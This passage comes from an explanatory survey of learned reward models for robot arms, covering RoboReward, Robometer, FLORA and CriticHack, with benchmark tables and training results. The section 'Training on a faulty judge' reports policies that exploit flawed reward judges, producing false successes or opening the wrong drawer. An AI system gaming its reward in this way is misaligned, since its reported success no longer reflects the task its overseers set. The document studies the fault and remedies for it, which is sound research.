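Training a general model is difficult mainly because most robot datasets consist of successful demonstrations and contain few failures. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) made failures by changing the instruction instead of the video. For example, a recording of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failed attempt to clean the pot. They also cut successful recordings short to show unfinished work. Together with real failures from another dataset, this gave about 45,000 training examples, each scored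 from 1 to 5. Without the artificial failures, the smaller of their two models had an average error of 1.45 points instead of 0.85.

People checked every label in the accompanying benchmark of 2,831 recordings. The larger model was off by an average of 0.67 points on a five-point scale, the best result among 22 models and slightly better than GPT-5 mini's 0.69. On 1,000 recordings of robot policies that people had scored themselves, its average error was 0.77. Both averages are below one point, but errors of that size can still make a near miss look like a success.

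Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained the reward model in *Robometer* on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot. For successful demonstrations, they assumed that progress rises steadily with time, so the frame halfway through gets 0.5. Failed attempts have no such obvious scores, so the team used comparisons instead. The system creates these automatically by pairing a success with a failure, a video of the right task with one of a different task, or a normal video with one that is partly rewound. The preferred video is the one that better completes the instruction, so the labels don't reflect anyone's personal taste.

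The team tested Robometer on 976 recordings from three institutions whose data it was not trained on. They measured ranking with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. With progress labels alone, the score was 0.31. Adding comparisons raised it to 0.54, and adding failed attempts raised it to 0.64, which, without ties, would mean 82% of pairs were in the right order. RoboReward reached at most 0.50. A network trained on Robometer's data without a pretrained vision-language model scored 0.01. That network was also much smaller, but the size of the drop suggests that pretraining supplies a lot of information that is missing from the instructions.

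Both teams then used their models to improve policies on real robot arms. The table gives success rates over 20 attempts per task. Each pair of tasks used a different arm and starting policy.

| Task | Before training | RoboReward | Robometer | Other source of reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a toy monkey on a towel | 5% | 50% | Not tested | Person 75%; Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 10% |
| Open a drawer | 10% | 80% | Not tested | Person 90%; Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 45% |
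| One-stage task | 20% | 55% | 85% | Not tested |
| Two-stage task | 20% | 20% | 70% | Not tested |

In the first two rows, the person said only whether each attempt had succeeded. RoboReward recovered much of the benefit of that feedback without anyone watching the robot. The improvement from 20% to 85% with Robometer took at most 45 minutes, and people only had to put the objects back between attempts. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues attribute RoboReward's lower scores partly to its tendency to give the maximum reward when the robot picked up the wrong object.

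### Setbacks and hidden views

A model that has learned that later frames show more progress may do badly when a robot undoes its own work. Liang, Lin and colleagues tested 27 reward models and ways of querying general models on 1,117 videos of real robots carrying out 52 tasks. They marked when each part of a task was achieved or lost. They also looked for misplaced objects, cameras that missed the decisive moment, and motion without effect, such as wiping with an empty gripper.

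Judging finished attempts was much easier for GPT-6.1 Sol and Flora-Rewarder, a robot reward model from October 2026, than following a task from second to second. Given several attempts at one task, they chose the most complete one in at least three quarters of cases, while random choice would have succeeded in fewer than half.

| Model | Improvements detected | Setbacks detected | Reported setbacks that were real |
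|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, comparing two images | 92% | 36% | 33% |
| Robometer | 87% | 26% | 18% |
| Flora-Rewarder | 75% | 47% | 17% |
| RoboReward, smaller model | 26% | 4% | 21% |

In one video, a robot putting books back knocked over the shelf. Of the nine models whose scores the paper plots, only five lowered their scores when the shelf fell, and two ended with higher scores than before the fall. General-purpose models detected drops more readily than misplaced objects. Recognizing a drop as a setback doesn't require knowing the task, but a neatly misplaced object looks like progress unless its destination is checked against the instruction.

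One remedy is to train on real setbacks instead of rewound videos. *Event2Reward* (2026) uses stalls, reversals and recoveries from failed attempts to teach a model when progress should stop or fall.

Hidden objects also caused errors. More than a third of the single camera views in the benchmark gave partial or insufficient evidence, and nearly every model was less accurate when the decisive view was missing. None of the tested interfaces could report that the evidence was insufficient, whereas the people who labelled clips for Christiano and colleagues could answer "can't tell". Most models that compared pairs of images still reported progress when the camera showed nothing relevant to the task. Adding cameras helped models with a separate input for each view, and often made up for a poor main view.

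### Force, manner and taste

A camera can't show how hard a gripper squeezes a cup, just as the clips in Christiano and colleagues' experiments couldn't show torque. Reward code can penalise the force if a sensor or the simulator reports it and the language model includes a term for it. Sampled frames can also miss visible contact. Robometer uses eight frames to score a whole attempt. In a 20-second video, evenly spaced frames would be almost three seconds apart, so a brief knock against the sink could fall between them.

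The score may not reflect how a robot performs a task, even when the difference is visible. RoboReward's rubric gives full marks, a 5, when the final state satisfies all the requirements, so a robot that sets a cup down gently and one that slams it down should both get a 5 if the cup doesn't break. Liang, Lin and colleagues cite a real-robot study in which learned reward models scored unsafe behaviour too highly when human evaluators rejected it.

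*FLORA* (2026), which presents Flora-Rewarder, notes that public benchmarks don't test whether a model can find the moments when a robot acts poorly. Its own test has 40 recordings of two-armed robots, in which people labelled action quality at 4,861 time steps. This test comes closer to measuring how a robot does its work, though general action quality is still different from one owner's idea of a pleasant movement.

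Personal taste is even harder to capture, because these models calculate a score from only an instruction and a video. Two owners who type "carry the cup to the sink" get the same score for the same movement, even if one values speed and the other silence. They could add "quickly" or "quietly", but tests of task completion don't show whether the score responds properly to such words. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) also finds that vision-language models can give the same trajectory contradictory rewards when the instruction is merely paraphrased.

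Pretrained models therefore mostly supply knowledge that people share, such as the usual meaning of "open the drawer" or the fact that water belongs in the glass. Preferences that differ between owners still have to come from each owner, either in words or through choices like those of the volunteer who guided the jumping humanoid.

### Training on a faulty judge

A model that judges most recordings correctly can still provide a bad reward, because training changes the behaviour it has to judge. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), an agent was trained on a nut-assembly task using only a vision-language model's yes-or-no verdicts as the reward. The predicted reward rose during training, but the agent never completed the task. The model had often reported success too early, and the agent learned to produce more of those false successes.

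This failure is easy to notice by checking the robot, but Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a less obvious one in *CriticHack*. Their simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. They trained the same starting policy with different rewards and counted how often each resulting policy opened the middle drawer and how often it opened the upper one further instead. They also tested most of these policies on a real arm, with 120 attempts per row.

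| Reward | Success, simulator | Wrong drawer, simulator | Success, real arm | Wrong drawer, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| RoboReward | 23.1% | 25.7% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Simulator's completion check | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Robometer scored a success higher than an attempt that opened the wrong drawer only 54% of the time. A random success outscored a random failure 85% of the time, but most failures were attempts that achieved almost nothing. An engineer who looked only at the success rate would also conclude that Robometer was working.

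Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula for training that keeps a policy close to where it started. In simplified form, with one score r for each outcome c, it is

$$p_{\text{after}}(c) \propto p_{\text{before}}(c)\, e^{r_c/\beta}$$

A smaller β lets the reward change the policy more. The next table uses Robometer's average scores and 1/β = 2. The score for other failures follows from the overall average of 0.32.

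| Outcome | Share before | Average score | Factor e^(2r) | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right drawer | 17% | 0.64 | 3.60 | 30% |
| Wrong drawer | 14% | 0.61 | 3.39 | 23% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.18 | 1.43 | 47% |

Robometer scores the right drawer slightly above the wrong one, but the wrong one still becomes more common because it only has to score better than the failures it replaces. The simplified calculation comes fairly close to the measured shares of 27% and 25%.

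The fault arose because Robometer recognised drawer-opening but not which drawer the instruction meant. When the team changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that had opened the middle one. This is consistent with the earlier real-robot results, where Robometer helped a policy stop moving the wrong object, because telling two drawers apart by position may be harder than telling different objects apart.

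In another task, the robot had to stack a bright red cube and ignore a similar one. Robometer gave higher scores to cubes taken from one of the two starting positions, whichever cube was there. When the wrong cube started there, training raised the rate of wrong stacks from 20% to 69%. When the team swapped the cubes, training eliminated wrong stacks. The team had predicted both results from the untrained policy's scores.

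### Adding explicit checks

The simulator's completion check avoided the problem because it measured how far the middle drawer had moved. It also led to at least as many successes as Robometer in this test, so a designer who has such a check may not need a learned judge. A learned judge is more useful where nobody can write the check or where rewarding only success gives too little guidance.

A second learned judgement is a poor substitute for an explicit check. Robometer's published training method ends an attempt when the model's estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. In a related drawer experiment, 89% of the attempts that opened the wrong drawer met this condition, compared with 73% of the successful attempts. As before, training with this method made wrong-drawer failures more common.

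Luo and colleagues kept Robometer but added a little symbolic information about which objects the instruction names. After each simulated attempt, their system returns all other objects to their starting positions, renders the images again and has Robometer score them. If the robot opened only the upper drawer when the instruction named a different one, the new images show the upper drawer back in its original position, so the attempt gets a low score. The average score for wrong-drawer attempts fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the overall average of 0.27.

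Training on these scores gave 31.3% success and 16.0% wrong-drawer failures in the simulator, almost the same as with the completion check. On the real arm, success was 18.3% and wrong-drawer failures were 10.8%. In the stacking task, wrong stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. A stricter rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object moved, failed on the drawer task because successful attempts often nudged the other drawers. The learned judge could still reward attempts with those small movements, while the reset removed the credit for moving the wrong object.

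The reset requires a simulator that knows where every object is. Without one, people can still look for the fault before training. They watch 120 to 512 attempts by the starting policy, mark those that act on the wrong object, and compare the average score of the marked attempts with that of the attempts they could replace. This comparison correctly predicted whether wrong-object failures would increase in all nine of the team's main studies, although the team made two of the predictions after training. The comparison covers only mistakes that someone has thought to mark.

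Explicit criteria can also guide the model that judges behavior. *D&A* (2026) has a vision-language model describe what happens in a video before assessing it against a written rubric, because models that start by assessing progress often report it in failed attempts. This method extends the two-stage questions of RL-VLM-F, and the paper reports that it matches or exceeds specially trained reward models. CoRe, another system in Liang, Lin and colleagues' survey, starts from a formal reward written as code and adds a correction learned from a vision-language model's preferences. Its structure resembles that of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' repaired rewards, but a model supplies the labels instead of a person.
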